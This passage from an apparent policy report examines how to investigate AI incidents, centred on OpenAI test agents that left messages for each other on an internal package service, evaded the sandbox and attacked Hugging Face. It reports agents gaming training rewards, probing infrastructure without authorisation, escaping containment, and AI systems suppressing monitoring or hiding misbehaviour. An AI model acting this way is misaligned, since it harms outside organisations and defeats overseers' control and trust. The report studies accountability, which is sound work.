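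| They can request any relevant record and interview anyone involved, including the people who took the decisions. The report lists every refusal. | Partly met. OpenAI supplied more data on request, but its staff's decisions were out of scope. |
| They choose how to select the evidence, and they test what is missing. | Largely met by the third visit. |
| If AI analyses the evidence, a model from another developer and human readers check a random sample. | Not met. OpenAI's models did the analysis, with spot checks by the investigators. |
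| The company can correct errors and ask for cuts on stated grounds, such as security. Someone else settles disputes, and nobody can cut a conclusion. | Not met. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR marked the cuts it thought important. |
| The company can't block or indefinitely delay publication, or withdraw access before the work is finished. | METR published after four weeks, but nothing it disclosed about the terms guaranteed this. |

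Of these rules, companies are most likely to resist the one on redactions, because a mistake could expose a trade secret or help an attacker. They could agree in advance on a referee, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, who would read the disputed passage in private and rule within a few days. The referee would need to reject any redaction meant only to spare the company embarrassment.

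## Judging whether the developer could have prevented the failure

Nobody asked the METR and Redwood investigators whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An inquiry into that question has to establish what caused the failure, whether the developer could have predicted it, and whether a precaution worth taking would have stopped it. It has to answer these separately, because a developer may cause a failure that nobody could have predicted, or ignore a clear warning about a problem that no precaution worth taking would have fixed.

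### Causes in the model and its surroundings

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- System factors are features the agent has wherever people use it, such as its training data, the way it learned from feedback, its system prompt and its scaffolding.
- Contextual factors belong to the occasion: the task, the tools and the information available.
- Cognitive errors are mistakes in handling all this. The agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly, or carries out a sound plan wrongly.

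In the paper, "cognitive" is only a label for mistakes that an investigator can observe, and it does not imply that agents think as people do. Of the three groups, cognitive errors come last before the harm, but they arise from the other two.

All three played a part in the Hugging Face incident. The context included impossible tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The system factors included training that rewarded cheating. One agent was supposed to recreate a hidden software library, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. The cognitive error was the agents' belief that the scorer would read their transcripts. METR understands that OpenAI's setup included no such check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed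 without the break-in.

Each cause suggests a different repair, such as removing the impossible tasks, isolating the agents or changing the rewards. But someone at OpenAI also decided how to supervise the test, and the three groups of causes have no separate category for that decision. Ezell and colleagues partly modelled their approach on an aviation scheme that treats supervision as one of four levels of causes, which run from a pilot's unsafe act up to the organisation.

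### Tracing causes up to management

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) that routinely covers management. It treats an accident as a failure of control, whereas an older style of analysis looks for a chain of broken parts.

Investigators begin with the limit that should have held, such as a rule that agents under test must not reach outsiders' computers. They then draw a diagram of everyone and everything that could have enforced it, showing who could give instructions to whom and what information came back. For OpenAI, the diagram would include the sandbox (the sealed test environment), the monitoring tools, the on-call staff, the research managers, the executives and the board. Investigators ask what each person or team was responsible for, what they did, what they believed,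 and why their actions made sense to them at the time. Finally, they look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication, time pressure or standards that slipped gradually.

An investigator listing the chain of events at OpenAI might write "leaders did not recognise the agents' messaging", while one using CAST would ask why the leaders handling the 5 July alert did not know about the message board when two other groups of staff had already seen it. In its plan of action, OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and promises to settle which teams must respond and who may pause a test. This suggests that nobody was clearly responsible for the problem, though OpenAI does not say so.

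Judging whether the developer could have prevented a failure requires a lot of material from inside the company. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, cite a 2022 study in which Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk behind the Uber crash in Tempe, many of them organisational or cultural. They point out that the case was unusual because transport investigators had published so much about it.

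A CAST analysis can list many management failings without showing which of them mattered, because investigators can find poor communication in almost any organisation, including those that have had no accident.

### Testing a suspected cause

Investigators can do experiments to investigate causes inside the model. METR proposed several in a post on 28 July 2026, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access outside researchers would need.

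Investigators would first rerun the models involved. They would put each model back in the same situation many times, change one condition, and compare how often it misbehaves. OpenAI did something similar after the incident. It tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. This finding is relevant to whether OpenAI could have prevented the incident, as well as to what caused it, because OpenAI already had a product with that kind of software and prompt.

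Investigators can also search the training data. They give an AI model a written description of the behaviour and have it check how often the behaviour occurred in training and whether it was rewarded. In its own search, OpenAI reviewed millions of runs and found that agents' unauthorised probing of infrastructure increased during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised messaging rose sharply.

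A rising curve does not prove that those rewards caused the July attack, since the model was learning many other things at the same time. The developer could test this with an ablation, which means going back to a checkpoint from before the model saw the suspect examples, repeating the training without them, and rerunning the incident. If the model misbehaves less, the examples contributed. Repeating a large training run is expensive, so investigators would probably have to use a smaller model, and the result might not hold for the original. Removing one cause at a time may also show little if several causes combined, as OpenAI believes they did in its GPT-4o update.

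In an invented case, an agent deletes a customer's files, and investigators repeat the task 400 times with the new model and 400 times with its predecessor. The new model deletes files in 12 runs (3%) and the old one in 2 (0.5%). If the two models were equally prone to deleting files, each of the 14 deletions would be about equally likely to come from either, and the chance of 12 or more coming from the new model would be about 0.6%. So the update very probably made the behaviour more common. The size of the increase is less certain. The best estimate is sixfold, but the figures also fit an increase of less than one and a half times, or of more than twenty.

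The result does not show which part of the update caused the damage. The update also cannot be the whole cause, because the old model sometimes deleted files too.

To make the comparison, investigators need the saved weights of both models and the same tools and prompts. Without the old weights, they would have nothing to compare the 3% figure with, so they could not tell whether the fault was new or had been there for years. They could not use a repaired version of the new model, because the repair may have changed the rate. METR and Redwood had no access to OpenAI's main model, but OpenAI has kept that model's weights, so someone could still run the test.

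At a rate of 3%, 100 runs of this task before release would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one deletion. But the investigators knew which task to repeat only because of the incident. Before the release, it was one of thousands that the developer might have tested, so the calculation doesn't show that the developer should have caught the failure.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that, in the Hugging Face case, testing the finished model before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants developers to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and is working to become such an evaluator. But the dates support the argument, since agents were already leaving each other notes during training in May.

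### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments that measured hindsight bias. In the first, students read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account, while each of the others also read a different version of how the war had supposedly ended. Students who were given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, and those who were told the British had won put it at 57%. False endings had a similar effect on the students who believed them, so the higher estimates can't be explained by students recognising the true outcome.

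Fischhoff then asked people who had been told an ending to answer as they would have if they had not known it, or as other students who did not know it would. They still overestimated how likely the ending would have seemed, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

In 1995, Sam Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether the same bias affects judgments of negligence. One group of participants played officials deciding, before any flood, whether a city should pay for a precaution to protect property by a river. Another group played jurors deciding, after a flood, whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Both groups received matching evidence and were told that the precaution was justified if the chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Only 24% of the officials wanted the precaution, but 57% of the jurors found the city negligent for not taking it.

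A third group played jurors who were also warned about hindsight and told to think of other ways events might have turned out. In this group, 56% found the city negligent, so the warning made almost no difference.

These were volunteers with an imaginary case, and professional investigators may do better, but it would be unwise to count on that. If a warning does not work, it is safer to use reviewers who do not know the outcome. An inquiry could take the file for an alert exactly as the on-call staff saw it, mix it with files from alerts that came to nothing, and ask ten experienced responders from other companies which tests they would have stopped. The staff's decision looks poor if eight would have stopped the test, but normal if only two would have, in which case the lesson is probably about training or the design of the alert. The inquiry would need the original file, and after a famous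 incident it would also have to disguise the details.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI's own timeline shows where such a review would help. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory, a shared service that supplied the agents with software packages, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents soon began leaving similar notes.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Records that would help to judge it |
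|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | OpenAI describes no action. | The team's notes; who received them; any rule on reporting such behaviour |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym, and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. | They advised that the run did not need to stop. | The alert as it appeared on screen; the instructions for on-call staff; earlier alerts of the same kind and how they turned out; the reasons for the advice |
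| 5 July | After an outage, responders found an unauthorised administrator account on Artifactory, and added software that could run commands. | They took the service offline, saved its storage, cancelled the agents' passwords and rebuilt it with fixes. | The incident file; whether anyone looked for earlier alerts; what the responders thought the agents were trying to do |
| 7 July | OpenAI describes no new warning. | The tests resumed. | Who approved the restart; how staff tested the repairs; which alternatives they considered |

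The alert of 27 June may look more damning now than it did to the staff at the time. ExploitGym is a hacking test, and hackers scan networks, so the staff may have thought the agent was doing roughly what it was there to do. Agents had gained administrator access the evening before, but the staff probably did not know, because OpenAI describes this as a finding of its later investigation. The tool's past record would also matter a great deal. Dismissing the alert was an understandable mistake if the tool had raised 200 similar alerts that spring and all were harmless, but not if it had raised three and two were serious. The strongest point against the staff is that they had identified the message board and the route to other systems, which went well beyond an ordinary scan.

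By 5 July the evidence was stronger, because responders could see that someone had taken control of the service. They aimed their repairs at the agents, so they seem to have understood where the attack came from. The repairs appeared to work, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But less than two days after the rebuild, agents had found another way to the internet.

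Restarting the tests was defensible if the leaders thought they had dealt with a software flaw. It was much harder to defend if they knew that agents had been looking for ways out since May and telling each other what they found, because fixing one flaw would not stop the agents from looking for others. An inquiry would have to find out how hard the earlier findings were to reach before judging whether the leaders' failure to understand the agents' messaging was reasonable or neglectful. Notes in a private chat would suggest that the developer had no channel for such reports, while unopened notes linked from the incident file would suggest carelessness.

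The difference may not matter much in court, since the law often treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but it is the most useful thing for other developers to find out. The Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's report for having little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. That criticism is fair, although OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded.

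Stopping the run on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the attack. OpenAI stopped its tests for two days in July, and the attack still followed. It had also trained the main model while the message board was available, so the agents might well have tried the same thing in the next run. A pause would have helped only if staff had used it to find out what the agents were doing and then isolated them properly.

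OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system after the incident, so an inquiry should run the version that existed in early July, if OpenAI kept it.

### How much care was reasonable

A developer does not have to take every precaution that might have worked. American courts judge negligence by asking what a reasonable person would have done, and a well-known formula from a 1947 case makes this test more exact. In that case, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the loss it would cause (L). Under this formula, failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less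 than P × L.

Most precautions lower a risk without removing it, so the comparison is between a precaution's burden and the reduction in expected loss. Suppose a $2 million test would cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. The expected loss would fall by $4 million, from $5 million to $1 million, which is more than the test costs, so the developer should have run it. This conclusion assumes that somebody would have acted on the result, and that the $2 million includes the cost of any delay.

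The inquiry should judge the decision by the risk as it could be estimated beforehand. If the evidence at the time put the risk of a $100 million harm at 1%, and a test would have cut it to 0.2%, the expected saving was $800,000. Skipping a test that cost more than that was reasonable, even if the harm happened the following week. But if staff arrived at 1% by carelessly overlooking an open bug report, the inquiry should use the figure a careful team would have reached with the same information.

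The same arithmetic applies to the decision of 27 June, here with invented figures. If a two-day pause cost $500,000 and the worst plausible outcome was a $50 million harm, pausing was worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of that harm by more than one percentage point. On-call staff could therefore have had good reason to pause even if they were fairly confident that the alert was harmless. OpenAI's willingness to stop for two days in July suggests that it could afford the pause.

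Nobody has a reliable figure for P when a failure is of a new kind, and the formula can make a guess look like a measurement. So courts also consider what others in the industry do, which is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive. OpenAI could argue that its precautions were perhaps no worse than usual, because agents being tested by Anthropic and UK AISI also acted against real organisations. Hand rejected that kind of defence in a 1932 case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied them. Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

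A developer's own commitments can be better evidence, because they show what it thought was necessary and feasible before the incident. If its framework required a pause after a certain kind of alert and staff carried on, it will struggle to argue that pausing was unreasonable. But a company may promise less if every promise can be used against it, so an inquiry should also ask why a developer with few commitments did not make more.

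Since the incident, OpenAI has expected staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. This rule would very likely have stopped the run of 27 June. American courts generally do not accept such later improvements as proof of negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them. A safety inquiry can use them to judge what was feasible, as long as it does not treat the new rule as if it had applied in June.

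Some would prefer that liability not depend on how careful the developer was. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI fits an existing category in American law, which covers activities such as blasting whose risks nobody can fully remove. Whoever carries on such an activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. This rule would simplify compensation and give developers a reason to take precautions that no court had thought of. But other developers would not learn from it which precautions work, so a safety inquiry would still have to study whether the failure could have been avoided.

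### The dispute over "rogue agents"

People often describe the Hugging Face attackers as "rogue". In September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI", where METR's president gave the evidence published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to this language in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that a model has no intentions of its own to answer for, and that its outputs result from people's decisions. OpenAI's managers set the agents' goals and limits, and resumed the tests after a serious compromise. An investigation that starts from the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it", because the failure then looks like a strange new event that nobody could have expected.

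They prefer to speak of conventional safeguard failures, and they count 64 days of them, from the first warning on 26 May to 29 July. OpenAI knew by 20 July that its models were involved, but did not report that the main model's family had been shut down until 23 July, and found one more version still running on 29 July. The word "rogue" can hide the fact that, during those last nine days, OpenAI knew what the agents had done, and how quickly it could find and stop every copy depended on its own preparations.

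But their account also has problems. Under the date 27 June, they mention roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. According to METR, that traffic took place between 8 and 13 July, on a board that did not yet exist in June. The earlier date makes the June alert look far more alarming than it could have been to the people who handled it. They also describe the May signs as "ignored" and the June alert as "overridden", though OpenAI's report does not establish how staff interpreted either.

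There is also a good case for studying the model's behaviour itself. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, calls this work "model forensics". It warns that a harmful action does not prove that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not want. The model may have acted for an innocent reason, and researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found one. Without this work, an inquiry could blame a company for a dangerous model when the fault was a confusing instruction, or make the opposite mistake.

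OpenAI's change of mind is an even better argument. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later came to see that models resorting to "misaligned strategies" on hard tasks had driven it. The security repairs of early July closed the known hole but did not change the agents' behaviour, and they failed within two days.

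So the behaviour and the management decisions belong in the same inquiry. Investigators need to establish what the agents were inclined to do before they can tell which precautions would have worked. They can then judge whether managers should have taken those precautions, given what the managers knew about that inclination. "Rogue" is a poor word for a report because it suggests that nobody was in charge. An investigator can instead state what the agents did, that OpenAI had not instructed them to do it, and what its staff had decided beforehand.

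Richards and colleagues studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database and found that having an identifiable responsible party did not lead to better accountability. Only 48 cases had a recorded response. Many of the cases without a response involved large technology companies that had both built and operated the system. The database depends on news reports and began to label responses only in 2023, so it will have missed some responses. Still, the finding suggests that even when the responsible company is known, its decisions will go unexplained unless somebody has the power to ask about them.

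### What to infer when records are missing

Investigators will rarely find every record they want. How they should interpret a missing record depends on whether people would normally have made it and why it is missing.

Suppose investigators find no written reason for a decision to continue a test, and initially think it equally likely that the staff were careful or careless in making it. At this company, careful staff write down their reasons 80% of the time and careless staff 30% of the time. A missing note is therefore three and a half times as likely from careless staff (70% against 20%), which raises the chance that they were careless to about 78%. At another company, careful staff write down their reasons only 20% of the time and careless staff 10%, so a missing note raises the chance only to about 53%. These figures are invented, but an inquiry can find the real pattern by checking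 how often the same team explained its other decisions.

The reason for the gap matters just as much. If the developer deleted the record routinely, before anyone had cause for concern, investigators can infer little about what it contained. Deletion after a serious alert is more suspicious, and deliberate destruction is more suspicious still. American federal courts make a similar distinction for electronic evidence. If a party should have kept material for a lawsuit and carelessly lost it, the judge can remedy the harm to the other side. The judge may tell a jury to presume that the material was unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

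Because a safety inquiry does not aim to punish anyone, it can state its doubts more exactly. It might write that it found no evidence that the leaders knew of the May findings, that it could not examine their messages because the company had deleted them, and that it therefore reaches no conclusion about whether they knew. Reporting only the lack of evidence would mislead readers.

If every gap in the records led to a finding of "undetermined", though, a developer would do best by keeping no records. When a record that the developer had promised or was required to keep is missing, the inquiry should treat its absence as a failure in itself, whatever the record would have shown. It should also stop giving the developer the benefit of the doubt on the point the record would have settled. For instance, if OpenAI wanted to argue that its staff had good reasons on 27 June, OpenAI would have to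 produce those reasons.

When evidence about an AI agent's actions is missing, the agent may have removed it rather than the company. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure. Investigators need to know which people and systems could have altered a transcript before they draw any conclusion about the company from a gap in it.

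## Getting candid evidence while lawsuits and prosecutions go on

The engineers who handled OpenAI's alerts in June and July 2026 could probably explain their decisions better than any document can. But they have good reason to say little, because several government bodies and private plaintiffs are trying to hold someone responsible. The aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe would give them more reason to be cautious. The NTSB traced much of the failure to Uber's management, but Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the test driver in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

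Companies have their own reasons to keep quiet. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites research that OpenAI published a month later on how hard it is to supervise more capable models. Other developers needed to know both things, but their lawyers will have noticed that the complaint used them against OpenAI.

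*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others about how companies respond to data breaches. It found that lawyers often told the forensic firm not to recommend improvements, restricted who at the company could see its conclusions, and in many cases asked for no written report. This leaves the company with less to hand over in court, but also makes it harder for its engineers to learn from the breach.

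### What the existing protections cover

American transport law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits while leaving the facts available. Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the US Code bars the use of any part of a board accident report in a civil suit for damages arising from that accident. The board's regulations apply this only to the report that contains its findings and probable cause, so lawyers can still use its investigators' factual reports. NTSB staff may also testify about facts they found, but not give opinions on the cause. In a suit over the Tempe crash, a plaintiff could have shown the jury the car's speed and sensor data, but not the board's opinion that Uber had an inadequate safety culture. The plaintiff would have needed other witnesses to prove that the safety culture was inadequate.

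The bar covers only suits for damages, so it doesn't apply to criminal trials. The same rule for AI might not have kept an investigator's report out of the California case either, because Bonta is asking for civil penalties, court orders and the surrender of profits. The rule also doesn't keep what witnesses say private, since the NTSB routinely puts interview transcripts in its public docket.

Cockpit sound recordings have stronger protection. A party to a lawsuit normally can't obtain them, or the parts of the transcript that the NTSB has held back. After reviewing the material in private, a judge can make an exception if the party could not get a fair trial without it, but must then limit who has access to it. The rule exists largely for the sake of pilots, who have to work next to a live microphone, and that reason doesn't apply to an AI agent's transcript.

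The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects people who report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration tried collecting such reports itself in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before they add a report to a public database.

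A pilot who sends NASA a report within 10 days of a violation can avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names. An AI scheme on these terms might have protected whoever reported the alert of 27 June, but it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later.

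Legal privilege is the protection companies use most. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A related rule protects "work product", the documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither covers the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn* in 1981. An engineer who told the company's lawyer what an alert looked like can decline to repeat that conversation but must still answer questions about the alert.

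### Capital One and the limits of privilege

Capital One, an American bank, tested these limits after a hacker stole data on about 106 million people in 2019. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, for help responding to incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work on the same terms, except that Mandiant would now report to the lawyers.

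Customers who were suing Capital One asked for Mandiant's report. In May 2020 a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to produce it, and a district judge upheld the order in June. Capital One clearly expected lawsuits by the time Mandiant wrote the report, but the court ruled against the bank because it decided that Mandiant would have written much the same report without them. The bank had arranged the work before the breach, and had first paid for it out of a business budget rather than a legal one. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

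Under this test, an AI developer's review after an incident could easily fall outside the work-product rule. A company that has promised the EU a root cause analysis of every serious incident would struggle to argue that it wrote one only because it expected a lawsuit. Showing a protected document to outsiders can also end its protection, which discourages a company from sharing its best analysis with an investigator.

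A company can keep more of its findings secret by running two investigations. After a data breach in 2013, the retailer Target had one team investigate for ordinary business purposes and another for its lawyers. In 2015, a court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the second team's work. This arrangement is legitimate, but the company's engineers may then never see the most candid analysis.

### What the official inquiries have obtained from OpenAI

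The first requests came from members of Congress who could not compel OpenAI to comply. On 10 August, 29 members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the Hugging Face incident and answer 23 questions. Among other things, the letter asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI and at what point it could have halted the attack (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

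OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. In an open letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had referred the members to its conference talk, its blog post and reports by METR and others, but had not released the logs. He listed nine questions that OpenAI had not answered. One was how the models had been classified under its Preparedness Framework, when and by whom, which should take only a line or two in a good decision record. Another was how often its models had reached the internet from tests without permission. OpenAI had acknowledged earlier cases in a footnote but had not said how many there were. Publishing that number would carry little of the security risk that justifies withholding complete logs.

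Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who chairs a Senate homeland security subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI on 10 September. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hawley sent 16 questions, due by 1 October, and called it reckless that OpenAI had kept testing after it detected the behaviour. In response, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's "extensive investigation" and published report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). A Senate subcommittee can subpoena documents and witnesses, and the Senate can go to court if a company refuses to comply. Hawley does not appear to have subpoenaed OpenAI by early December.

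On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and its unnamed source said the FTC planned to make senior executives testify. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, but if it refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas and declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

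The FTC's investigation also covers METR, according to Semafor's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026). METR can promise a company confidentiality, but a contract can't override a subpoena. In future inquiries, engineers who speak frankly to outside investigators will therefore have to assume that the investigators' notes could reach the government.

State attorneys general have similar powers under their own laws. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) used a state law on deceptive trade practices to order OpenAI to produce documents. California served its subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later.

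| Inquiry | What it can compel | What OpenAI has supplied, as far as is public | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House members' letters | Nothing | A reply that relied mainly on published material; no logs | Second deadline was 15 September; no fuller reply appears to be public |
| Senate subcommittee | Documents and testimony, if it issues a subpoena | A general statement to the press | No published findings; apparently still open |
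| FTC | Documents, written answers and testimony | Unknown | Demands sent on 14 October |
| Alabama attorney general | Documents and an appearance | Unknown | No published outcome |
| California attorney general | Documents and testimony, now also through the lawsuit | A count of incidents, public material and some redacted messages | Lawsuit filed on 16 November |

Bonta alleges in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two figures may not count the same kind of incident, and they come from a party to a lawsuit. But the larger one is at least a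 rough answer to a question that Casar had asked twice without success.

Otherwise the subpoenas seem to have produced little. Bonta describes the rest of OpenAI's response as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer has. METR and Redwood had obtained far more without any power to compel disclosure. But the terms they worked under kept managers' decisions out of their inquiry, and California wants to know about those decisions. The lawsuit may now reveal much more, since a court can order a party to hand over its internal messages.

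### The dispute over candour and accountability

GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, under which a developer that reports early and candidly would be spared certain penalties. Suppose a developer discovers a serious near miss that nobody outside the company knows about. Its lawyers think there is a 20% chance that the story will come out even if the company stays silent, and that the fine would be $20 million whether or not the company reported it. Without a safe harbour, a company that cared only about money would stay silent, because the expected cost of silence is $4 million and the cost of reporting is $20 million.

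A safe harbour that cut the fine for those who report an incident to $3 million would reverse that choice. To get the same result through punishment alone, a regulator would need a fine for concealment above $100 million. It could also combine the two, for instance by fining those who report $5 million and those who hide an incident $40 million. Better protection for whistleblowers would also help, because it raises the chance that a hidden incident comes out.

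Opponents reply that this would let a few very rich companies escape accountability. Nguyen and colleagues think talk of "rogue" agents already obscures that accountability. Aviation has no-blame investigations, but it also has a regulator that can ground an airliner and take away a pilot's licence. No American agency has comparable authority over AI developers, so if investigators don't assign blame, perhaps nobody will.

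Anonymity is also harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Pilots, controllers and others send NASA roughly 100,000 reports a year, and a report with the names removed could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so readers would know which one an anonymous report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board came from.

Critics can also point to documents that courts have forced other industries to hand over. Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in 1994, and by the 1998 settlement the companies had produced more than 30 million pages of internal documents, including nicotine research they had kept from the public for decades. No voluntary inquiry would have obtained those documents. But the case took nearly four years, and lawsuits often end in private settlements that leave the documents sealed. Other developers running the same kind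 of test as OpenAI needed the lessons within weeks.

Courts are good at obtaining a company's written records but much worse at getting someone to explain, without rehearsal, why an alert looked routine. A safety inquiry needs that explanation to work out how to make the next alert clearer. This is a good reason to protect what people tell investigators, but a much weaker reason to let the company withhold its documents from a court.

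### Does protection lead to more reports?

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports since 1976, which suggests that people trust it. But we can't tell from that total how much the waiver of penalties increased reporting, because nobody knows how many pilots would have written to NASA without it.

Denmark provides a better test. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment if they reported their own mistakes. A law passed that year made reports confidential and protected anyone who reported within 72 hours from penalties, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, or negligence caused by drink or drugs. The next year, Naviair, the national air traffic control company, received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international aviation safety group.

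Those figures probably overstate the effect, because the same law made reporting compulsory and many of the new reports concerned minor events that controllers had not previously reported. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, the fairest comparison, still roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. The legal duty to report may account for part of that rise.

These schemes protect individuals. The closest evidence for companies comes from price-fixing. Since 1993, the first member of a cartel to confess to the US Justice Department before an investigation starts has automatically escaped prosecution, together with any employees who cooperate. According to the department, applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. A safe harbour from prosecution can still require the company to compensate its victims, as this one does.

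This success comes partly from each cartel member's fear that another will confess first. A developer hiding its own near miss has no such rival, though an employee or a victim may go public. Hugging Face went public first in July, so a safe harbour reserved for companies that come forward before anyone else would not have helped OpenAI with the attack itself, but it could have rewarded a report about the message board in May or June.

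People also fail to report for reasons other than fear. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14% of cases of harm to Medicare patients. Staff hadn't recognized most of the missed cases as something to report. OpenAI's on-call staff may have made the same mistake on 27 June. If so, a promise of no punishment wouldn't have helped, but a clear rule about agents leaving their test environment might have.

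There is no comparable evidence for AI developers yet, which is a good reason to run a pilot, as GovAI suggests, before writing a permanent exemption into law. The pilot should measure more than the number of reports, such as how many reports contained facts the authorities did not already have, and how many incidents still came to light first through a victim or the press.

### Protecting statements but not original records

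A compromise would protect what people tell investigators and the investigators' analysis, but not any record that existed independently of the inquiry. The explanation an engineer gave investigators in August would stay out of lawsuits, as would the investigators' view of it. The engineer's note from 27 June, the alert and the agents' transcripts would remain available to a court. Giving a document to the inquiry must not protect it, or companies would hand over their most damaging documents to keep them out of court.

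This goes further than American transport law because it covers interviews as well as the board's conclusions. It is closer to Annex 13, the international aviation standard, under which countries should keep witness statements confidential unless a designated authority decides that the case for releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations. To be of much use for AI, the protection would have to cover suits for penalties as well as damages and bind state attorneys general as well as federal agencies, which would take an act of Congress. Plaintiffs would lose only the use of the interview, since they could still question the engineer who gave it under oath.

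Documents that a company writes after an incident are harder to classify, because the company could claim that almost any of them is analysis for the inquiry. The test from the Capital One case would work here too. If the company would have written much the same document without the inquiry, as with an incident ticket or a repair plan, the document is an original record.

A serious problem with the compromise is that staff who know a court can read their notes still have a reason to write less, even if their later interviews are protected. A legal duty to record the reasons for certain decisions would help, because omitting them would then break the law. Explaining to staff that a note can protect them would also help. In a negligence case, an engineer who wrote "same pattern as the last 40 harmless alerts" on 27 June would be in a far better position than one who had written nothing.

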